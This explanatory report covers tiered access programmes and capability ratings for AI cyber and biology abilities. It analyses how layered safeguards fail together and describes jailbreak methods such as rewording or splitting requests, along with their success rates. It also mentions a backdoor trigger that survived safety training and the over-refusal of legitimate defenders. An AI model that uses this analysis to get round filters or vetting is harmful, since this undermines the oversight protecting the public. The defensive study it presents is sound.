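# Tiered access and graded safety ratings for AI capabilities when risks are correlated

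## What access tiers, safety ratings and correlated risk are

Companies that build advanced AI models increasingly give some users more of their models' capabilities than they give others. An access tier is a level of permitted use of an AI system, with its own entry conditions and safeguards (measures intended to prevent harm). Anyone may open an account on the lowest tier, while a higher one may admit only security teams, or only firms that clients hire to attempt break-ins. A safety rating is a grade or level that a developer or an outside body gives to a model, deployment or company to summarise its risk or its protection against risk. Tiers and ratings both depend on estimates of how often protections fail. Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If protections tend to fail together in this way, an estimate that considers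 each one separately will be too low.

### Why developers give different users different access

Finding flaws in software is a clear example of a skill that helps both defenders and attackers. Such a flaw, called a vulnerability, lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended. Defenders and attackers both start by reading the code, noticing the mistake and confirming that some input triggers it. Their work differs only after that, when a defender writes a patch and an attacker writes an attack. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the AI developer Anthropic was giving a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. It describes how the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash a machine remotely just by connecting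 to it, but the maintainers heard of it first and fixed it.

A developer cannot easily train a model to patch software vulnerabilities without also making it better at exploiting them. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in these skills; both came from the same general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one test on roughly 7,000 entry points into a set of code repositories, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, took full control of none.

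The wording of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a maintainer preparing a repair or an intruder preparing an attack. A model that treats everyone the same must either obstruct the maintainer or help the intruder. To distinguish between them, the developer needs to know who is asking, who they work for, and whether they have permission to test the system. Access tiers let the developer collect this information once, before granting access, and use it for later requests.

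Timing is a second reason for developers to restrict access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the company's restricted release as a window in which defenders could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. It also describes a way of dividing access that does not depend on vetting alone. A customer may receive only the model's finished work, such as a suggested patch, with no means of prompting the model to write an attack.

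### From staged release to structured access

Tiered access predates the security models of 2026. Researchers first debated it as a question of which models and code to publish and which to hold back. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) showed how clumsy that choice could be, using DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users could get nothing out of it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Staged release, in which a developer gradually widens the circle of recipients, gives the developer time to watch for trouble, but nobody can recall a file that others have already copied. Shevlane's alternative, structured access, keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets people use it remotely. The developer can then set rules,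 monitor use and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or a programming interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places both methods on researcher Irene Solaiman's scale from fully closed to fully open models, with some control lost at each step towards openness. Today's access tiers are a form of structured access with several standing levels instead of one.

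### Three meanings of "tier" and "level"

Developers and commentators use "tier", "level" and "grade" for three separate things. Levels of user access describe what a given customer may do with a system. Levels of capability describe how much harm a model could help someone do if there were no safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protection. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, the label "High" applies to abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Grades of safety describe how well a company or product controls the danger. They may be based on practice, such as whether the company tests its models and has a plan for responding to what it finds, or on performance, such as how often attacks succeed.

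These terms are easily confused, partly because some labels cover more than one of them. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) referred both to a class of models with a substantially increased risk of catastrophic misuse and to the standard of protection those models had to meet. A reader who sees "level 3" may therefore think it means that a model is dangerous or that it is well protected.

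The scales also run in different directions. The highest access tier usually has fewer automatic blocks than public access, and so less technical protection, because the developer relies more on having checked who the user is. A single model, with one set of abilities, may also be offered at several access tiers.

### Safeguards and the idea of layers

Four kinds of safeguard recur in nearly every scheme. The developer trains refusals into the model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests, often using people's ratings of its answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A system-level filter is software outside the model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Identity checks establish who the user is, using evidence such as a passport or a company's registration number. Through monitoring, the developer reviews use as it happens or afterwards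 and can close an account that shows a suspicious pattern.

No safeguard is reliable alone. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed developers' published figures on prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate had been falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Developers respond by stacking safeguards, so that an attack that gets through one may be stopped by another. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it is usually pictured as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only where holes line up all the way through. In the report, the slices are training, deployment, monitoring after release and, last, society's ability to absorb or recover from harm.

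The picture makes layering look better than it may be, since it invites the viewer to imagine that the holes fall at random.

### Correlated failure and common cause

Suppose a front door has two locks that open with the same key. A thief who steals the key can open both. The theft is a common cause, which is a single fault or event that makes several protections fail at once. If the locks had different keys kept in different places, the thief would have to steal both, and a thief who managed to steal one would usually fail to steal the other.

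The second lock still slows down someone who picks locks, even though the same key opens both. Whether two protections are independent therefore depends on the threat as well as on the protections, and a test against lock-pickers would not detect the shared key.

Safeguards can also have correlated failures without sharing a part. For example, if two locks come from different makers and have different keys, an amateur burglar will probably defeat neither, while an expert will probably defeat both. Over many attempted burglaries, the locks will fail together far more often than chance would suggest, because burglars vary in skill. Prompts vary in a similar way, and an unusually clever one may be hard for every safeguard to stop.

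The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from the operating record of commercial nuclear power plants and from formal risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. It found this unsurprising because such failures can defeat the duplication that designers built into the systems.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the point to AI. In their example, ten safety techniques each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and harm follows only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. Real systems fall somewhere between, and the gap is so wide that even a modest tendency to fail together can matter more than an improvement in any one technique. Dung and Mai conclude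 that research should often favour a technique that is more likely to fail, provided that it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

Failures can also cluster because one sets off the next, as when the collapse of one bank starts a run on others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the older financial idea of systemic risk to such cascades. Cascades need different remedies from failures with a shared cause. A barrier between two banks may stop a run from spreading, but it doesn't protect them from a bad investment that both already hold. The failure of credit ratings for mortgage securities before 2008 was closer to this second case.

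### Four places where correlation can arise

The layers of protection within a single product can fail together. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put a filter in front of it. If the filter is itself a language model that learned from similar examples, a request in an unfamiliar cipher may get past both. Dung and Mai point to an experiment in which three standard methods of safety training, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. They also compared seven techniques for making models safe against seven ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though with notable variation. They did not consider monitoring or other outside controls. In a tiered system, passing an identity check loosens the filter, so a stolen high-tier account weakens both layers, even though a forged passport has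 little to do with an oddly phrased request.

A developer's access tiers can also fail together. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, offers approved security professionals three tiers, which include the same models but differ in how far the company relaxes the safeguards. Any weakness in the model itself is therefore present on every tier, and a trick that a user discovers on a tier with light filters might also work on one with heavier filters. Other designs change the model as well. The upper tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives partners a more advanced cybersecurity model, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Using a different model gives some reason to expect different failures, but only a weak one if the two models share training data, an ancestor or a filter.

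In the third case, the models come from different developers but may still share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems may have in common: training data, ancestry, training procedure, surrounding software, methods of checking and the standard they are checked against. Choosing a second vendor changes the training procedure and part of the ancestry, but the data typically remains shared because vendors draw on much the same public text and code. The paper cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine leading models. At least 62 per cent had vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. This is evidence about coding errors and does not establish that the same attack would work on all the models. Ghanem also makes a larger claim, which he labels a hypothesis, that AI systems which build, defend and test software will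 fail together if they have common origins. Hacker and colleagues distinguish several models failing together from the simpler situation in which many services depend on a single model and fail when it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of networks of interacting AI agents.

Developers can also fail together as organisations, more because of their decisions than their software. Two companies may hire the same outside testers, rely on the same test questions or rent computers from the same supplier, so that one oversight leaves both exposed. Engineering standards have traditionally treated a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the builder. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots,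 for example by licensing the same model. Companies can also fail together when their models have no data, code or ancestry in common. Dung and Mai note that a higher "safety tax", the money or performance given up to make a system safe, gives developers more reason to avoid it. If a rival's release raised this tax for everyone, several companies might cut back their testing in the same month. An investigator would have to look at budgets, release schedules and contracts with testers to detect this, because giving the companies' models identical prompts would not reveal it.

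## How developers build access tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules for their cybersecurity access tiers in help pages and announcements. These documents are good evidence of what the companies designed, but weaker evidence of how strictly staff apply the rules, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### How the two programmes began

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. Refusal training and automatic monitoring still applied to everyone, but verified users could do higher-risk work with less friction. Researchers who wanted even more permissive models could ask for an invitation. OpenAI still prohibited all these users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

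Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, admitted far fewer participants. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received Claude Mythos Preview, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it intended to offer Mythos-class models widely once it had refined its filters on a less dangerous model and they were good enough. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

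Meanwhile, Anthropic ran an early version of its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), with a single level of access, for its Opus and Sonnet models. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, security professionals could apply to have the default blocks lifted on activities that are also useful to defenders, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approval did not lift the blocks on activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

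The public got a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, in June. It passes some risky requests about security and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the early CVP into one programme with three tiers.

### Inside Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards for members by a different amount on each tier, but leaves its safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, in place.

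| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a suspected vulnerability is real | Also authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks and exploit development | Also authorised tests of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
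| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants apply through an online portal as a business or an individual. Individuals show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations add their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and confirm that they have certain account protections. Defense Access requires little else. Anyone on a paid plan can apply, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

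Red Team Access has more requirements. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A company with its own red team must document its security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. It must name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It must also show the team's skill with certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

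Specialist testing firms have fewer requirements to meet. They need one credential, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without one can instead offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. They are decent evidence that a firm does real security work, but poor evidence about each of the 75 people who may get access. To vet those people, Anthropic relies partly on the firm's own statement that it runs background checks.

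For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government. Applicants must show they have authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfers, and describe the work they cannot do on the Red Team tier. Operating a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and the company steers most infrastructure operators towards Defense Access. Glasswing members move into the top tier without a new review for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

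The government's influence extends beyond individual applications, since a single official decision can close a tier to all its members at once. Anthropic once made Mythos 5 unavailable and restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government had approved this and lifted export controls.

Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capability on or use it for something else. It also weighs the risk that someone could legally compel a member to give up access.

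#### Accounts and monitoring

Vetting is of little use if an outsider can steal an approved user's login. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, on every tier. Red Team members must use a phishing-resistant form, such as a hardware key, which a fake login page cannot capture. They must also work from company accounts and company-controlled devices, and restrict what their networks can send out. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

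Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. In its application rules, Anthropic asks members to replace these keys at least every seven days, but its developer console activates the top two tiers only when keys are turned off altogether. From 15 December 2026, the same will apply to Defense Access, which will also require phishing-resistant logins. As a replacement for keys, Anthropic recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials with limited permissions, described in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The console can enforce a rule about keys, but other conditions, such as background checks, rely on the applicant's attestation.

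Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review the alerts that its automatic systems raise. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. There are exceptions for organisations that already have an agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing. An upcoming system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the customer will also do any human review by default. This protects confidential work, but it makes an organisation responsible for noticing misuse by its own staff.

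#### Limits that apply to everyone

On every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, but attackers can avoid this rule by not stating their purpose. Red Team members still face real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

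Approval covers a member's own systems, but work for clients needs separate permission. A security firm may apply to run a managed service, in which its staff use the model and the client sees only finished results. In early October Anthropic was not yet reviewing products that customers operate themselves. It has since begun accepting applications for defensive products of this kind, provided customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output.

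#### How much each tier blocks

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of exercises in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security reported that, for ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

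Those 34 successes are 68 per cent of the attempts. Opus 5.5 scores 67.6 per cent with no safeguards, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes as effectively the same result. So a Red Team member has the model's full ability on this kind of work, and protection against a dishonest or impersonated member has to come from vetting, account security and monitoring. Ten challenges are a small sample, but the difference between 50 blocks and none is too large to be due to chance.

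Members also get access to new models as Anthropic releases them, without reapplying. A firm approved in October for Mythos 5.1 can now use Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's figures, the newer model scores 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench and the older one 61.7 per cent. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, but the firm passed its checks when the programme offered a weaker model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

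OpenAI replaced its February pilot with a programme called Daybreak. By June it was giving trusted defenders the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, after a preview that had only been more permissive than the standard model. On 10 August it divided the programme into two tiers, which it described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. It covers finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Members use the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level filters that screen other users' security requests. The model itself is unchanged and still refuses some requests, such as penetration tests on live systems.

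Daybreak Red is for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Its main attraction at launch was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training GPT-5.6 Sol further to make it better at specialised work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, and less likely to refuse. The training reduced refusals more clearly than it improved specialised skills. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. However, Sol did best on a harder benchmark under the standard limit on steps, and it also wrote better vulnerability reports.

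Both tiers admit individuals as well as organisations, whereas Anthropic's Red Team Access does not admit individuals. OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors their use, restricts what they may do and requires them to sign legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key. OpenAI strongly encourages members who use Codex, its coding agent, to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them, but does not require it.

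OpenAI has also been more permissive about work for third parties. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how OpenAI's partners use its cyber models for customers, including for penetration testing and incident response. OpenAI says Daybreak's users include defence and law-enforcement bodies, the kind of organisation that Anthropic treats more cautiously in its rules.

OpenAI has since added steps within the tiers in response to stronger models. In September it rated its next general model, Astra, "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above "High" in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced security functions before Daybreak Blue did. The model is more restrictive with accounts that OpenAI considers risky, which in effect puts them in a tier below the public one.

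GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. It was also rated Critical and was at first available only to selected Red customers. Its users go through extra identity and account checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

Like Anthropic, OpenAI loosens only the safeguards around the model on its Blue tier, but on Red it also weakens the model's own refusals. A model without those refusals would be more dangerous if it were stolen or leaked, because nobody would need to trick it into helping with harmful tasks.

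### What OpenAI's completion rates imply about its layers

To measure the difference between its tiers, OpenAI assembled a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, bypassing a login check or gaining extra privileges on a machine. It counted how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its public safeguards and 2.0 per cent on Daybreak Blue. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

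The difference between 1.5 and 2.0 per cent is the most informative about the layers, because it compares the same model with and without the filters. Trained refusals alone stopped 98 per cent of the requests, and adding the filters raised the total to 98.5 per cent. On this set, the model would have refused nearly all the requests that the filters blocked.

Out of 1,000 requests, the model alone would answer 20. The filters stop 5 of those and let 15 through. Whether the two layers fail together also depends on how many of the 1,000 the filters would block by themselves, which OpenAI did not publish with the other figures. If the filters would block 900 and failed independently of the model, they would stop 18 of the 20 and let 2 through. The actual figure of 15 is more than seven times as high, which would be a sign that both layers miss the same requests.

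Heavy overlap is the more likely explanation for 15 of the 20 getting through. Independence would predict the same result only if the filters blocked just 250 of the 1,000, and filters designed to screen security requests probably block far more than a quarter of a set like this. The evidence is still thin, because OpenAI did not state how many requests the set contained, and in a set of 200, half a percentage point is one request.

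Blue is still useful despite its low figure. The requests in the set are the kind that OpenAI reserves for Red, while Blue helps with milder requests that the model is willing to answer but the public filters would block by mistake. This division persisted in the next generation of models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks on a test of remote attacks, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused them all.

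#### Plain requests and determined attackers

One of OpenAI's published examples is an undisguised request for a program that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it with and without filters. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused it, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Any competent safeguard should recognise such an obvious request, so it is unsurprising that two safeguards both do.

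A determined attacker rewords the request, splits it into harmless-looking pieces or invents a setting in which it seems legitimate, and keeps whatever works. Such inputs are called jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 98 per cent of plain requests, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is large, but the two sets contain different requests, so it doesn't measure the effect of disguise exactly.

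The risk of correlated failure depends on how many of the jailbreaks that beat the model would also get past the filters. The completion rate for plain requests doesn't measure this, because attackers search for the few prompts that work instead of drawing them at random from a test set. OpenAI also tests its filters against jailbreaks, and for GPT-5.6 it added filters that read the model's internal activity while it processes a request. These may catch a disguised request that would fool a filter that sees only the text. But they depend on the model's own representation of the request, so an input that distorts this representation could in principle defeat both the model and these filters.

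Anthropic's filters appear to do most of the blocking. When Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on Opus 5.5 to the Red Team level, completed exercises rose from none to 34 out of 50, as many as the model completes with no safeguards. Trained refusals would have continued to hold the number down. Red Team members therefore lose the layer that blocked most requests, whereas OpenAI's Blue members lose one that was largely redundant on the hardest requests. The comparison is loose, because a model may treat a multi-stage exercise as an authorised test and help more readily than it would with a bare request for an exploit.

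### The same idea in biology

Anthropic has begun to apply tiers to biology, amid fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic already let some users work without the filters after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

The newer Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives professional researchers access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development. The safeguards outside biology still apply to them, just as the biology safeguards still apply to members of the CVP. Someone who wants the model's full ability in both fields therefore has to join both programmes.

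Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, with a very broad biology filter, knowing that it would block harmless questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the filter's rules to exempt harmless uses. The revised filter intervenes 85 per cent less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions, but it still passes questions about research and development to the weaker Opus models, so working biologists gain little from the change and need the verified tier.

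### What the tiers share

Access tiers share much of their underlying systems, even though they appear separate and each has its own access requirements. The table separates what the companies' documents establish from what an outsider can only infer.

| Shared part | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Daybreak Blue uses the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on it. | Many jailbreaks that work on GPT-5.6 Sol also work on GPT-5.6-Cyber. |
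| Identity provider | The firm Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies of Claude users who verify their identity. | One provider serves both Daybreak tiers. |
| Account system | Applicants for every CVP tier use one portal, and an organisation's administrators assign its tiers. | Blue and Red members share OpenAI's ordinary account system. |
| Monitoring | Anthropic normally requires data retention and human review of alerts on all CVP tiers. OpenAI monitors both of its tiers. | The same detection software and staff cover every tier at each company. |

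The consequences of a fault depend on which part of the system it affects. A filter on the public tier may still block a trick that overcomes the shared model's trained refusals, but Blue has no such filter.

Identity checks are a less complete shared cause of failure across tiers. Anthropic relies on Persona to hold users' documents, so a weakness at Persona could let impostors verify themselves as individuals and perhaps reach Defense Access. That weakness alone would not get them onto the Red Team tier, which requires evidence about an organisation from other sources, such as certification bodies and public registers. The higher tier therefore has an additional and partly independent protection.

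Administrators are a more worrying shared point of failure because, once Anthropic has approved an organisation, they can add users up to the cap without a new application. The rules allow only members of the named team on the top two tiers, but someone who controls an administrator's account could try to ignore this rule. Anthropic advises members to keep each tier in its own workspace or cloud account, which limits the damage from a stolen user login but protects less against a stolen administrator login. As a deliberate safeguard, if an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose CVP access together until it is back within the limit.

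Monitoring matters most on the highest tiers, because they have the fewest other protections. The same software probably covers every tier, so a pattern of misuse that it fails to detect would go unnoticed on all of them.

### The dispute over narrow and broad access

Both companies agree that they should vet users before lifting safeguards, but they disagree about how many defenders to admit and how soon. Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic gave the central argument for admitting few. Wide release of Mythos-class abilities would require highly robust safeguards, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* conceded that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. If a developer cannot trust its safeguards, it has to rely on its choice of users to prevent misuse, and it can vet 200 organisations more closely than 20,000.

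The completion figures strengthen this argument, because a member whom OpenAI approves for Daybreak Red by mistake gets a model that answers 95 per cent of advanced requests, with little to stop a harmful request when it is made. The delay also gave defenders time to find vulnerabilities. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified ones between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of them critical or high in severity.

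CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some partners. The data are rough, however. ETV Bharat noted that they come from 33 reports whose authors classified their findings differently. They also count flaws found, including those not yet repaired, which still endanger the software's users.

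Supporters of broad access argue that attackers can get capable models despite restrictions. OpenAI argued in February that many capable models would soon be widely available from different providers, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and no access programme will stop them. Restrictions therefore mainly burden people who obey them. Some security researchers make this complaint about Daybreak Blue, according to The Vanguard USA. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

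Narrow access can also leave out defenders with few resources. Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, which already employ large security teams. Water utilities, community banks and local governments often defend old systems with few staff, and an attack on them can cut off essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to such defenders. By then 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Narrow access also has a political drawback. Axios described the developers as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

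The value of a closed access programme depends largely on how far the models available to attackers lag behind the restricted ones. If the lag is several months, defenders can repair many flaws in that time. If it is a few weeks, or if attackers can already do most of what they want with older models, the programme achieves little and leaves non-members exposed. The lag may well differ between tasks, which is a reason to restrict some capabilities and release others.

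Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices have converged. Anthropic went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It now also offers Defense Access to individuals and aims to decide within two days. Although OpenAI argues for broad access, it gave Astra's advanced security functions to a small group first and GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers.

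The case for broad access is strongest for analysing malware, finding flaws in one's own code and producing patches, because these uses clearly help small defenders and filters can still block the most dangerous steps. The evidence favours giving fewer users access to tools that write working exploits, because both companies' figures show that very little blocks a request once a user has access. A small utility that needs a break-in test can hire an approved firm instead of getting access itself. That works only if there are enough approved firms, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

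## How safety levels and grades are assigned

A developer has to judge how dangerous a capability is before deciding who should get it. Developers make this judgement themselves by comparing each new model with thresholds they set in advance. Outside organisations also grade companies on their safety practices and models on how they behave in tests. Most of these ratings cover one model, company or safeguard at a time, so they don't show how many would fail together.

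### Developers' capability thresholds

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm instead of only amplifying existing ones, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends how strong the safeguards should be.

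The required protections also depend on the type of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology or chemistry requires security against theft and, if the model is released externally, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only security against theft. The 2025 version did not specify the response to a Critical rating.

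That gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was testing Astra. After a few days of internal evaluations and consultation of expert opinion, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary, but the company was already working on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It confirmed the rating in September. So OpenAI may begin to treat a model as Critical once tests can no longer show that it lacks the dangerous ability, even if no one has proved that the model has it.

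Anthropic's scheme has changed more. Its first policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels as sets of protections that models would need as they became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put these protections in place in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 uses the levels only as names for protections already in use. For future capabilities, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

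The policy has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth concerns automating research. None is specific to cyberattacks, so Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers do not follow from any of them.

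At the first threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls for exempted users, red-teaming and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. At the second, it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

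Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and tests models for early signs that they are approaching one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind was the only one of twelve companies to cover all four of the risk areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. They also found that DeepMind relied heavily on discretionary wording, such as promises to update the framework "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that an update extended the framework to misalignment and to models used inside the company, but that it remains unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. None of these findings includes an estimate of how often DeepMind's safeguards would fail together.

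### Deciding that a threshold has been met

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research unusually precisely, but applying it still took a good deal of judgement. The company considers the threshold met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a model's effective scale grows 9-fold. At double speed, it grows 81-fold in a year, because two years of progress happen in one. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower bar, because it does not necessarily double the speed of progress.

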